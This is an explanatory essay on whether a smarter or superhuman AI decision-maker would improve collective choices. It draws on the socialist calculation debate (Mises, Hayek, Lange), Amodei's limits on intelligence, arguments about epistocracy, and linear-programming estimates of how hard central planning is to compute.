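# Does Greater Intelligence Improve Collective Decisions? The Limits of Expertise and Central Planning

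## What does it mean to say that a smarter decision-maker would decide better?

A collective decision is a choice that binds or affects many people. Governments, firms, electorates and markets all make such decisions (no single person sets the price of wheat, but it affects everyone who buys bread). The belief that cleverer people would make these decisions better is very old. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and many modern states leave interest rates to economists at a central bank. Capable AI systems have prompted a stronger version of the belief, in which the decision-maker would reason better than any human.

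Many economists, political scientists and organisation scholars doubt that a lack of intelligence is the main problem with collective decisions. They point out that knowledge is scattered among millions of people, some of whom have reasons to hide it. Social effects are also hard to foresee, organisations distort what their members know, and people want different things. A much better reasoner might overcome only some of these obstacles.

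Intelligence here means the ability to draw correct conclusions and make good plans from the information one has. It does not include the information itself, authority, or resources. An expert has trained judgment and a large stock of facts in one field, so an expert's advantage over a clever amateur is partly intelligence and partly information. A superhuman reasoner is an AI system, real or hypothetical, that reasons better than the best human experts in nearly every field. This is close to what Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls "powerful AI". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and is cheap enough to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

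### Four versions of the claim

If a city has the money for one new hospital and must decide where to build it, the claim that a smarter mind would decide better can mean four different things.

In the mildest version, the mind is an adviser that ranks the sites, and the council reads the ranking and votes. Many people who like this version dislike the stronger ones. In a 2026 survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public views on AI, found that 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Yet only 3.7% wanted an AI to settle community decisions for them, while 49.7% wanted one that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The respondents came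 from an online panel and two thirds were under 35, so the figures do not represent any country's population. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports more scepticism, with most people doubtful about any use of AI in government, though many gave neutral answers or did not know.

In the second version, the mind plans the whole economy. Under central planning, one authority decides what is produced, by whom and for whom, instead of many people deciding separately. Such a planner would choose the hospital's site, as well as where the cement and nurses go and which other projects do without them. Amodei is "somewhat skeptical" that AI could do this, and he doubts that governments should hand over their economic policy even if it could. He does think that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or beat the 10% annual growth that several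 East Asian economies reached in the late twentieth century. Human planners there achieved it by intervening at a few key points and leaving most of the economy alone, which is a much smaller job than planning all of it.

In the third version the mind rules, and its choice of site binds the city whether or not the council agrees. Philosophers call this epistocracy, which Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* defines as rule by "those who know best". David Estlund put the standard objection in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from expertise. He argues that it is wrong to expect everyone to accept a supposed expert's authority when reasonable citizens can doubt the expertise. Jason Brennan, whose answer Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses,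 agrees that expertise alone does not entitle anyone to power, but holds that incompetence is a reason to withhold power from someone. Even if this justifies taking votes away from badly informed people, it does not by itself justify giving their power to an AI.

A larger gap in ability makes the problem worse. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that citizens normally keep a ruler in check by following its reasons, judging its record and removing it if need be. These checks depend on citizens being able to see what the ruler is doing, so they all weaken if its reasoning goes far beyond theirs. This problem is separate from whether the hospital site is good, so Estlund can grant that the machine picks the best site every time and still deny that it may impose its choice.

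The nearest real case is less radical than the title "minister" suggests. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as minister for public procurement, to root out corruption in contracts. Members of parliament shouted in protest. According to WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), the avatar told them, "I'm not here to replace human beings, but to help them." In November 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition deputies. According to Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court held that the disputed provisions set no general rules and created no new ministry.

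In the fourth version, many copies of one system fill the posts of an organisation, with no single mind in charge. The surveyor, the traffic modeller, the land buyer and the contract manager are all the same model with different tasks. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The council may well keep its vote, but the copies replace the staff.

### What the hospital decision needs

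Suppose the city has a million residents and two possible sites. The central site is 10 minutes from 900,000 of them and 50 minutes from the 100,000 in the eastern district, across the river. The riverside site is 16 minutes from the first group and 26 minutes from the second. A good decision needs at least seven things.

1. The facts. Someone has to know how many people live in each district, how long an ambulance takes at eight in the morning, and whether the riverside floods. Part of this is tacit knowledge, meaning that people know how to do something without being able to state it fully in words, as a driver does who always finds the quick way through. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that for an entire economy such facts cannot all be given to one mind.
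2. Honest reports from those who hold the facts. The owner of the riverside land knows the lowest price she would take, and she gains by naming a higher one. Economists call this private information: facts that only one party knows and may misreport.
3. The calculation. The average journey to the central site is (900,000 × 10 + 100,000 × 50) ÷ 1,000,000 = 14 minutes. For the riverside site it is 17.
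4. A forecast of effects. Families may move closer to the new hospital, nurses may refuse to commute to it, and the old clinic in the east may lose its doctors.
5. A way to combine judgments. The surgeons favour one site and the engineers the other, and the council has to vote, average their estimates or defer to somebody.
6. Agreed aims. The central site is quicker on average. The riverside site costs most people 6 minutes and saves the easterners 24, and nobody travels longer than 26. Which is better depends on the objective, the quantity a planner tries to make as large as possible, including the weight it gives to each good or person.
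7. People who carry it out. Builders have to build, neighbours have to refrain from suing, and the finance office has to pay. Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* (2025), makes the point with city water systems, whose good design everyone knows and whose construction residents, unions and water mafias block.

Calculation is the only part of decision-making that consists entirely of reasoning. Forecasting applies reasoning to data, so it is limited by the data available. Combining judgments is partly a statistical problem of working out whose estimates have been accurate, and partly a question of who is entitled to a say. Facts, honest reports, aims and people willing to carry out the decision are not forms of reasoning, though a good reasoner may be better at obtaining some of them.

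The needs also depend on one another. Moving the hospital from the centre to the river adds 6 minutes to each majority resident's journey and saves each easterner 24, so the central site has the shorter average journey only if the majority outnumbers the easterners by more than four to one. If the population register is out of date and 250,000 of the million residents really live in the east, the average is 20 minutes for the centre and 18.5 for the river, so someone who calculates flawlessly from the old register will pick the wrong site.

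### Amodei's limiting factors

Economists define the marginal return to labour, land or capital as how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes to treat intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He rejects both the idea that a superhuman reasoner would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

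He names five things that limit what intelligence can do alone. The outside world has its own speed, so a genius still has to wait for cells to grow and concrete to set. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where clever theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so the length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of its initial precision. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by the same amount of time. Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. The last limit is physical law, which no amount of intelligence can change.

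Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, because intelligence "routes around" them by designing better instruments or quicker trials. Some readers think he still concedes too much to the limits. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or circumvent these bottlenecks. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) makes the opposite criticism, arguing that Americans have had creative ideas for fixing health care and defence procurement for decades but lack the political will to act on any of them.

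The five factors cover some of the hospital decision's needs much better than others. "Need for data" covers missing data but not false data, such as a landowner's inflated price. Honest reports, the right to a say, the choice of aims and carrying out the decision all have to fall under "constraints from humans". Amodei mostly describes those constraints as friction, such as the regulations and misplaced fears that held back nuclear power. But an easterner who wants the riverside site would still object if the city had no regulations, so her objection is not friction. The list suits biology better than politics because nearly everyone in biology wants the cure.

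### Intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence is and answering that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. He realized that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means something narrower, such as skill with abstract concepts, then the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists do not run the world.

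Patel's explanation is that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful, on this account, because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he heads legitimate. Strategy games such as Go mislead us about power because their designers remove everything except reasoning. Patel therefore expects automated firms to win through ordinary capitalist competition, and does not expect one AI to outthink everybody. In the hospital example, he would bet on the fourth version over the third.

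Patel's evidence is weaker than his explanation. All his examples are humans, who differ little in intelligence compared with the gap people imagine between humans and superhuman AI. A trait can matter enormously and still correlate weakly with success among people who all have roughly enough of it. One of Patel's readers illustrated this by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The same reader observed that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share what it knows, so the cooperation that Patel treats as the scarce ingredient might come easily. But the copies would still have to win over the residents, the landowner and the council.

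Others reject the split between intelligence and social skill. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people hear "intelligence" and picture book-smarts, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, uses the word for what separates humans from mice, including the power to move a crowd. People use their brains both to notice that the landowner is bluffing and to persuade the angry neighbours, so a machine that could do everything brains do, and do it better, would be better at gathering facts and winning cooperation.

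The wide definition also survives the Stalin example better than Patel allows. Its best-known form comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula. The intelligence of an agent π is

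$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where μ runs over all computable environments, V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so that simpler environments count for more. Command of the Red Army belongs to the environment and not to the agent. Stalin would get credit for how well he would do across all the situations he might land in, most of them without an army. So the definition counts the skill of acquiring allies and information, and leaves out the allies and information that someone happens to have already.

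Much of the disagreement about smarter decision-makers depends on which of these meanings a speaker has in mind. Under the wide meaning, a smarter mind reaches its goals more often almost by definition, because a mind that kept failing to get the facts or cooperation it needed would not count as smarter. Those goals may not be the city's, however. Under a strictly narrow meaning, such as the computer scientist John McCarthy's "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", the sceptics are also right almost by definition, because intelligence does not include access to facts or cooperation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest dropping the word "intelligence". They write instead about capability and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment, and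 stress that people can intervene before capability becomes power. For example, a city can use a very capable system without giving it the final say.

No definition can settle how far better reasoning would help a decision-maker get missing information from the information in hand, and the answer varies from one need to the next. A sharp analyst given the city's water bills might notice that the eastern district uses far too much water for 100,000 people, correct the register, and move the hospital to the river. The landowner's lowest price is harder to infer because she has good reason to hide it. The residents may not have decided yet how many minutes of other people's time an easterner's 24 minutes are worth, in which case there is no answer for the analyst to find.

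## Why did Mises and Hayek think that no single mind could plan an economy?

The planner of a whole economy would have to decide whether cement meant for a hospital would do more good in a bridge or a block of flats. In a market economy nobody makes that decision. The hospital's builders pay the going price for cement, or use less of it or find a substitute if the price is too high. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist planner could not make such choices sensibly because it would have no prices to guide it. His article started the socialist calculation debate, and people who argue about planning by AI still use its arguments.

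### Mises and the missing prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) assumes that the community owns all the means of production, such as mines, machines and factories, and that people can trade the consumer goods the state gives them. Planners could learn how much people value these goods from the rates at which they trade them, such as five cigarettes for one cigar. But goods used to make other goods, such as steel and locomotives, have no prices, because the state owns all of them and nobody buys or sells them.

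Mises illustrates this with a new railway that could take several routes. Suppose the mountain route needs 20,000 tonnes of steel and 2 million hours of labour, while the valley route needs 10,000 tonnes and 3 million hours. The valley route is cheaper if a tonne of steel is worth more than 100 hours of labour, and the mountain route is cheaper if it is worth less. A private railway company can look up the price of steel and the wage, but a planner has only the two lists of quantities. To work out what the steel is worth, the planner would have to know what else it could be used for in thousands of other projects, which also use goods that have no prices.

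Mises considered two substitutes for market prices. The first, which many Marxists favoured, was to count the hours of labour in each product. Mises objected that this ignores how much scarce material a product uses. In his example, two products each take 10 hours of labour in total. One takes 8 hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. The other takes 9 hours of direct work and only one unit of the material. The second substitute was to let state-owned industries charge each other, as the divisions of a company do. Mises answered that those divisions get their prices from the markets around the company, and that no real price can form between a coal trust and an iron trust with the same owner.

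Mises allowed that planning could work in an economy where nothing ever changes, since it could go on repeating the pattern it inherited from the market. Otherwise, he wrote, the mind of one man, "be it ever so cunning", is too weak to judge the importance of countless production goods without some system of calculation. His argument is partly about the limits of human minds, which a superhuman reasoner might not share, and partly about the need for a common unit to compare goods such as steel and labour.

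### Lange's trial and error

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and socialist, accepted that planners need prices. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) he suggested, half in jest, that the future Central Planning Board should put up a statue of Mises for having made socialists face the problem. But he argued that the board could find these prices by trial and error instead of relying on a market.

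1. The board announces a price for steel, say 500 a tonne.
2. Every manager treats this price as fixed, picks the cheapest way to produce, and follows a rule about how much to produce.
3. If users order 110,000 tonnes and the mills deliver 100,000, stocks run down, so the board raises the price. Users then economise and the mills produce more.
4. If steel piles up unsold, the board lowers the price.

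The board repeats this for every production good until orders match deliveries. It never needs to know how any factory works. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner's recollection that people at the time felt Lange had "decisively won the argument". Lange also thought his system would improve on capitalism, because incomes would be more equal if nobody earned income from owning capital, and long-term investment would not swing with short-term opinion.

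Abba Lerner, another socialist, thought that Lange had copied the wrong feature of markets. *A Note on Socialist Economics* (Lerner, 1936) pointed out that Lange's rules made price equal to the average cost of production. Perfect competition produces that result only when it reaches equilibrium, which never happens in a changing world. Suppose planners have built a power station that is too large. One more unit of electricity costs 2 cents to generate, while the average cost, including the building, is 5 cents. A price of 5 cents turns away customers who would pay 3, although serving them would use only 2 cents' worth of resources. Lerner therefore told managers to produce at the least total cost and to expand output as long as buyers will pay the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit, even if the plant loses money overall. According to *Capitalism as socialism*, a later study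 of the debate, Lange revised his scheme in response to this criticism when he turned it into a book in 1938.

In theory, the result improves on real capitalism in one respect, because managers who must take prices as given cannot hold back output to raise them, as a monopolist can.

### Hayek and the price of tin

In the closing essay of *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), Friedrich Hayek first attacked the idea of competing state firms by asking who would judge the managers. In such a system, a board must decide which manager gets a machine and how much he may risk. There is no objective test of how large a risk is, so the board can judge a manager only by his record. But a manager with heavy losses may have been reckless, or he may have made a sensible bet that failed because of a new invention. Hayek expected boards to prefer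 managers who never take risks. Lerner's rule makes managers even harder to judge, since a manager who follows it correctly may lose money.

Hayek admitted that all these difficulties come "only" from the imperfections of the human mind, so he would not call central planning absolutely impossible. The difficulties may therefore apply less to a planner that is not human.

Hayek's later essays rely less on the planner's weaknesses and more on the limits of what the planner could know. In *Economics and Knowledge* (1937) he argued that economists' proofs about market equilibrium are tautologies until someone explains how people come to know what the proofs assume they know. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) applies this argument to planning. If one mind had all the facts about people's wants and the available means, Hayek wrote, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure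 logic. For any two goods, the rate at which one can replace the other would have to be the same in all their uses. Suppose an electronics firm would give up 3 kilos of copper for one more kilo of tin, while a cannery would give up a kilo of tin for 2 kilos of copper. Both would gain by trading 2.5 kilos of copper for a kilo of tin, so the original allocation was not the best one.

But no mind ever has all the facts. A shipper knows of a half-empty steamer, an estate agent knows which house is about to become vacant, and a foreman knows that a machine is standing idle. Hayek granted that a board of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but statisticians lose the knowledge of particular times and places when they add things up. A national figure for timber stocks lumps together planks that differ in quality and location, and a builder's decision may depend on those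 differences.

Hayek's example of tin shows how people can coordinate their plans even though each knows only some of the relevant facts. He gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative.

1. A mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Hayek stresses that it does not matter which.
2. The few people who know about it directly have to bid for other supplies, and the price goes from 20 to 25 a kilo.
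3. A cannery that could save a kilo of tin by spending 22 on lacquer now does so. A solder maker who would have to spend 80 to replace a kilo goes on buying tin.
4. The extra demand raises the price of lacquer, so other users of lacquer look for substitutes too. Makers of lacquer, and of the other substitutes, increase their output.
5. In the end tens of thousands of people use less tin, although nobody ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know why.

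The tin goes to the users who find it hardest to replace, although nobody compared the cannery's need for it with the solder maker's. Hayek called this a "marvel" and compared the price system to dials that an engineer watches without knowing what moves them.

Lange could have accepted nearly all of this, since his board would also raise the price of tin when stocks ran low. The disagreement is over how to find the right price. Lange's board would respond to falling stocks, but a trader may hear that a mine is flooding and buy before stocks fall. The price he pays can also depend on the grade of tin, the port and the day. The board would have to set prices as quickly and in as much detail for millions of goods.

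### Did Mises and Hayek make the same argument?

Lange thought the critics had retreated. By 1936, he wrote, they no longer denied that rational planning was possible in theory and doubted only that anyone could do it in practice. Don Lavoie, a historian of the debate, argued in 1985 that the two sides had talked past each other, and Boettke and colleagues largely agree.

Some admirers of Mises separate his argument from Hayek's. In *Why a Socialist Economy Is "Impossible"*, Salerno argues that Mises meant "literally impossible", and not merely that planners would lack decentralised knowledge. If Salerno is right, even a planner with complete information could not plan an economy, because tonnes of steel and hours of labour would still have no common unit. Hayek thought that with complete information, the remaining problem would be purely one of logic.

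Mises's text makes Salerno's position hard to defend. Mises concedes that planners might value a machine by working out which needs would go unmet without it. He denies only that they could express this value as a money price. But a planner who knew what each input was worth in this sense could compare the two railway routes without money, provided it could do the calculations. So Hayek's argument is the more serious challenge to a superhuman planner. People use that argument to mean at least three different things.

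### Scattered facts, tacit skill and undiscovered facts

On the simplest reading of Hayek, the facts exist but are scattered and change quickly. A foreman could report an idle machine in a sentence, for example. Greater intelligence would help a planner a lot here if it also had sensors and reports. Hayek wrote about an authority that received statistics, but a system that could read every warehouse's records would not need to lump different planks together as statistics do. It could also respond in seconds, which matters because Hayek held that economic problems arise only from change. Without sensors and reports, even a superhuman planner would have to guess that the machine was idle from indirect signs such as the factory's electricity use. With them, it would still depend on people to notice things and report them honestly.

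Another interpretation of the argument is that some of the knowledge a planner would need is tacit. As the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, people know more than they can tell. Hayek made a related point in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a lecture he gave in Kiel in 1968. He said that a worker is often useful because he can spot certain conditions, rather than because he has a skill he could describe to a government agency. The worker uses this ability only once he learns from market prices what people want.

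Better reasoning helps a planner less with tacit skill, because the skill is missing from the reports the planner receives. A planner might learn some of it by watching skilled people work, and how much AI could learn this way is an empirical question. The planner could also let the skilled people decide, but then it would no longer be planning that part of the economy.

Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* describes a case that does not fit neatly under either reading. A planner may know how much money Sarah has and that she needs a car to get to work. To find the best arrangement, it would also have to know that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount because she is the one asking. If the uncle has already decided to give her the discount, his decision is an ordinary scattered fact. If he has never thought about it, there may be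 nothing to report until Sarah asks.

That possibility leads to the most radical reading, that some facts are discovered, or even created, only when people trade and compete. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek argued that competition is how people find out which things are goods and how scarce they are, whereas economists normally start with a given list of scarce goods. Until someone offers a new kind of bicycle for sale, nobody knows what people would pay for it, possibly not even those people themselves. Thinking harder about the information it already has would help a superhuman reasoner least here, because that information doesn't contain the fact it needs.

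### Could a planner run its own experiments?

A planner could try to gather the missing facts, but how well this would work depends on whether competition discovers those facts or creates them. Hayek mostly described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He conceded that the market produces less than would be possible if a computer held all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire. If the facts already exist, a planner may be able to find them too. Huerta de Soto, in *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), goes further and holds that without private ownership and free enterprise the information "cannot be created".

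Much of the search does not seem to need private owners. A planner could sell the new bicycle at a different price in each of ten towns and see who buys it, since Lange's scheme leaves consumers free to spend their incomes as they like. The planner could also pay five rival teams to build a cheaper battery and close down the four that do worst. A superhuman reasoner would presumably choose better trials and learn more from each.

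It is harder to decide which of countless possible trials deserve money, how much, and for how long. In a market, people invest according to their own opinions, so an idea that nearly everyone finds absurd needs only one willing investor. A single planner could deliberately fund unlikely ideas, but it would choose them using one set of beliefs. If it used a million copies of one AI model as investors, they would probably share many blind spots.

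Mises and Hayek also thought that investors must risk their own money. The standard objection was that hired directors run large companies with shareholders' money. Mises answered that the successful ones own shares or hope to, and that no bonus scheme could give state managers the same attachment to the business. Hayek added that a capitalist's fear of ruin is balanced by the hope of a fortune, while a socialist manager would have only the fear. These arguments are about human motives, and an artificial manager might take bold risks without the hope of a fortune, though somebody would still have to decide how much risk it should take.

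Martinelli argues that a planner could not skip the trials by simulating the entrepreneurs, however advanced the AI. He distinguishes "reactive" agents, which work out how to reach a goal that someone has given them, from "proactive" ones, which come up with new goals, and he thinks that only entrepreneurs bring proactive agency to the economy. The distinction seems too weak to support his conclusion. An entrepreneur may invent a new product while pursuing a familiar goal, such as getting rich, and an AI system told to make a profit could do the same.

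Mises gives a better reason for doubt. He expected a new socialist state to rely for a time on remembered market prices, until conditions changed and the old methods no longer made sense. A simulation that had learned from records of real trade would have the same problem if the planner then abolished that trade. It would need new trials with real people to stay accurate.

A planner could avoid this by keeping many independent teams, giving each a budget and a stake in the outcome, and letting them sell whatever they liked. But that would recreate competition inside the plan. Hayek made the same complaint about the market socialists of the 1930s, who in his view had given up planning for "a more or less successful imitation of competition". So the existence of undiscovered facts is a reason not to shut down rival attempts to find them, whether humans or machines make those attempts.

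### What Hayek's argument leaves out

Prices reflect only costs and benefits that somebody pays for. If a tin smelter poisons a river and nobody charges it for the damage, tin is too cheap and canneries use too much of it. Markets also give no price for public goods such as a flood wall, which protects everyone behind it whether or not they have paid. Mises saw part of this, and gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall, whose beauty enters the accounts only through lost tourist traffic. He thought people could weigh the beauty directly, without a price. A planner can do that too, so better central judgment could improve on the market here, provided the planner knows how much people care about the waterfall.

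Knowledge can also be scattered where no market exists to gather it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll 2026) describes software companies in which a developer knows that a system keeps deleted data for 72 hours, while the managers know who the users are and how vulnerable they might be. Nobody knows both things, and no price combines them. In such cases Hayek is right that knowledge is dispersed, but that gives no reason to rely on a market.

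Markets can also get prices wrong. Hayek admired how users of tin can respond to a rise in its price without knowing the cause. But if the price has risen because speculators wrongly expect a war, a cannery will still switch to lacquer. Hayek accepted that the market's adjustments are never perfect and that prices work less well when they are rigid. He argued that the market should be compared with the alternatives people actually have, not with an unattainable ideal. This is a fair standard, but a much better reasoner would change which alternatives people have.

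Even competition that works as Hayek hoped may not be good for everyone. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, Witt (2013) accepts that competition quickly turns up new opportunities and lower costs, but points out that the consequences of innovation are inherently unpredictable, so fast discovery does not prove that the public benefits.

Finally, Hayek did not specify how much decentralisation is best. He wrote in 1945 that society needs "some form" of it, so that the person on the spot can use what he knows. But large companies plan a great deal internally, and the argument for letting companies decide instead of the state also supports letting branch managers decide instead of head office, with no clear stopping point. Hayek acknowledged in 1935 that general reasoning could not settle the matter, and that only detailed study of real economies could show how large the effects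 are. By 1968 he was more pessimistic about testing. He argued that where competition is useful, nobody knows beforehand which facts there are to find, so nobody can measure how many it missed. He thought the most one could do was compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not.

Easy access to powerful reasoning would help head office understand the branches' reports, but it would also help each branch manager act on facts that never reached head office. It therefore does not determine the right amount of decentralisation either.

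## If a planner had all the data, could it compute the plan?

Mises thought that a planner without market prices could not compare a tonne of steel with an hour of labour. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, while working on industrial problems, found a way to calculate such comparisons without a market. He assumed that the planner has all the facts that Hayek thought no single mind could have. His method therefore lets us ask how hard planning would be if calculation were the only difficulty.

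### A plan for bread and cloth

Mathematicians call the method linear programming. The planner chooses quantities that make a weighted total as large as possible while staying within limits on resources. Suppose an economy makes only bread and cloth, and the planner counts a unit of bread as worth 3 and a unit of cloth as worth 2. Each takes an hour of labour, and there are 100 hours. Bread also takes two hours of machine time and cloth takes one, out of 150. If *b* is the amount of bread and *c* the amount of cloth, the problem is

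$$\max\; 3b + 2c \quad\text{subject to}\quad b + c \le 100,\quad 2b + c \le 150,\quad b, c \ge 0$$

If the planner makes only cloth, labour runs out after 100 units of cloth, worth 200. If it makes only bread, machine time runs out after 75 units of bread, worth 225. The best plan is to make 50 of each, which uses up both resources and is worth 250.

With one more hour of labour, the best plan would be 49 bread and 52 cloth, worth 251. Labour therefore has a shadow price of 1, meaning that one more hour of it raises the value of the best plan by 1. An extra hour of machine time would allow 51 bread and 49 cloth, also worth 251, so its shadow price is 1 as well. An hour of labour is therefore worth an hour of machine time, although nobody has bought or sold either. The planner can also use these prices to judge new products. A pair of shoes worth 4 that takes three hours of labour and two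 of machine time would use resources worth 5, so the planner should not make them.

The planner cannot calculate the values of 3 and 2 in this way, because it needs them before it can start. Suppose it decides that cloth is worth only 1.4, with the same factories and workers as before. The old plan of equal amounts is now worth 220, while 75 bread and no cloth is worth 225, so the best plan is to make only bread. A quarter of the labour is then idle, so the shadow price of labour falls to zero, and that of machine time rises to 1.5.

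The planner doesn't need very exact weights, since 50 of each remains the best plan as long as cloth is worth between 1.5 and 3. A mistake just past the edge of that range also lowers the total value only slightly (5 out of 225 in the example), but the people who needed cloth get none. This happens partly because the weights are constant, while most people would value their first shirt more than their tenth. A planner could use weights that fall as people get more of a good, but it would then need to know how fast they fall.

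Kantorovich sometimes avoided weights by fixing the proportions of the goods and maximizing output in that "given assortment". If people must have two units of bread for every unit of cloth, the best plan is 60 bread and 30 cloth. But *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, points out that somebody still has to choose the proportions. How a society could agree on them is a political question that linear programming can't resolve.

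### Shalizi's thousand years

In 1936, Oskar Lange proposed a planning board that would find prices by trial and error. He later decided that computers had made the market obsolete. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be to put the equations on an electronic computer and get the solution in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, but he acknowledged that some problems might be too large for any computer.

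Shalizi estimated how large the problem would be. In 2012 the fastest methods with a guaranteed running time were interior-point methods, and the number of operations they need is proportional to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\; n^2\; \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of limits, and ε is the error that the planner will accept. If *n* and *m* both grow a thousandfold, the work grows by 1,000 to the power of 3.5, which is about 30 billion.

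According to the economist Alec Nove, the Soviet Union had 12 million identifiably different products in 1983. Good commercial software could solve a problem with that many quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi rounds this down to one second in the planner's favor. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the planner has to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 places, 12 million quantities become 12 billion, and the solving time rises from one second to 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. Goods that spoil would also need a separate entry for each date.

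Shalizi considered several ways to reduce the computation. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because the computing time depends on the error only through its logarithm. Raising the error from one millionth to one thousandth just halves the time. The planner could also follow Lange and calculate only the right prices, leaving people to buy and sell at those prices. But as far as anyone knew, calculating the prices was as hard as calculating the plan. The bread and cloth example gives some idea why. Both shadow prices are 1 only because labour and machine time both run out, and finding out which resources will run out is much of the work of making the plan.

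A planner could also split the economy into parts and plan each separately. But the parts would compete for the same workers, so plans made without regard to one another would clash. Shalizi noticed that these separate planners would look much like firms, and that the simplest way to make them take account of one another would be to let them trade.

Shalizi reports a result by Robert Axtell, who found that economies in which people trade in pairs come within ε of an equilibrium in a time proportional to *n*² log(1/ε). A thousand times as many goods would therefore take a million times as long, not 30 billion times. This supports Hayek's view that dispersed trade handles complexity well, but the traders are not solving the planner's problem. The equilibrium they approach depends on who happens to trade with whom first, and nobody has chosen the objective.

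### How faster solvers changed the estimate

Interior-point methods take few steps, but each step involves factorising an enormous matrix, which can fill a computer's memory. Newer methods take many more steps, each of which is cheap. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, describe the best-known solver of this kind, which Google distributes free. At its core is a simple pair of updates, which for a problem like bread and cloth are

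$$x_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\; x + \tau\,(v - A^{\top}y)\right)$$

$$y_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\; y + \sigma\,(A(2x_{\text{new}} - x) - r)\right)$$

Here *x* lists the outputs, *y* the resource prices, *v* the values of the goods and *r* the resources available. The table *A* records how much of each resource each good uses, and τ and σ set the step sizes. The first line raises the output of any good worth more than the resources it uses at current prices. The second raises the price of any resource that the plan is on course to overuse.

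Suppose that the solver starts with no output and zero prices, with τ = 10 and σ = 0.01.

1. It plans 30 bread and 20 cloth. If output rose by the same amount again, machine time would be 10 hours short, so the price of machine time goes from 0 to 0.1.
2. By the third step the plan is about 66 bread and 46 cloth, which is too much for both resources. Labour now has a price of 0.69 and machine time a price of 1.39.
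3. Bread now costs more than it is worth, so the fourth step cuts it to 61. The solver goes on correcting until it closes in on 50 of each, with both prices at 1.

This is close to what Lange wanted his board to do, except that the shortages are simulated, so nobody goes without bread while the prices adjust.

Applegate and colleagues tested PDLP on eleven very large problems, with between 125 million and 6.3 billion nonzero entries. It solved eight to within 1% of the best possible result in at most six days on one machine. The interior-point method in Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, solved three and ran out of memory on the rest. PDLP also had to satisfy each problem's limits almost exactly, which matters more than the last 1%. On a problem about the Irish electricity grid, an older solver that allowed small violations of the limits reported a cost that was off by more than 13%.

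A variable is a quantity to choose, such as the amount of bread, and it has its own column in the table *A*. Each limit has a row. An entry is nonzero if the activity in its column affects the limit in its row, so one variable can have several nonzero entries. The bread and cloth example has two variables and four nonzeros. In a large economy nearly all the entries would be zero, because each activity affects only a few of the limits. Bakeries, for example, do not use locomotives. The PDLP problem with 6.3 billion nonzeros has only 1.2 billion variables, so measured by variables it is about a tenth of the size of Shalizi's planned economy. Comparing its nonzeros with his variables would wrongly make it seem half the size.

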